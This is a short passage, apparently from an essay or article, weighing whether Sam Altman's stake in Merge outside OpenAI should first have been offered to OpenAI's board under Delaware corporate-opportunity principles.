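There is also a practical argument for letting Altman keep some ventures outside OpenAI. The company cannot pursue every promising idea, and a founder who had to surrender all of his might stop having them, or leave. Buying a minority stake in Merge also let OpenAI share the risk with other investors. But Delaware law does not require Altman to surrender every idea, and offering Merge to the board first would have been a small burden. The directors could have declined it, or let him proceed on the condition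 that OpenAI received shares on the founders' terms and that Merge did not recruit OpenAI's researchers. They may have done so, but OpenAI has not said whether they did.
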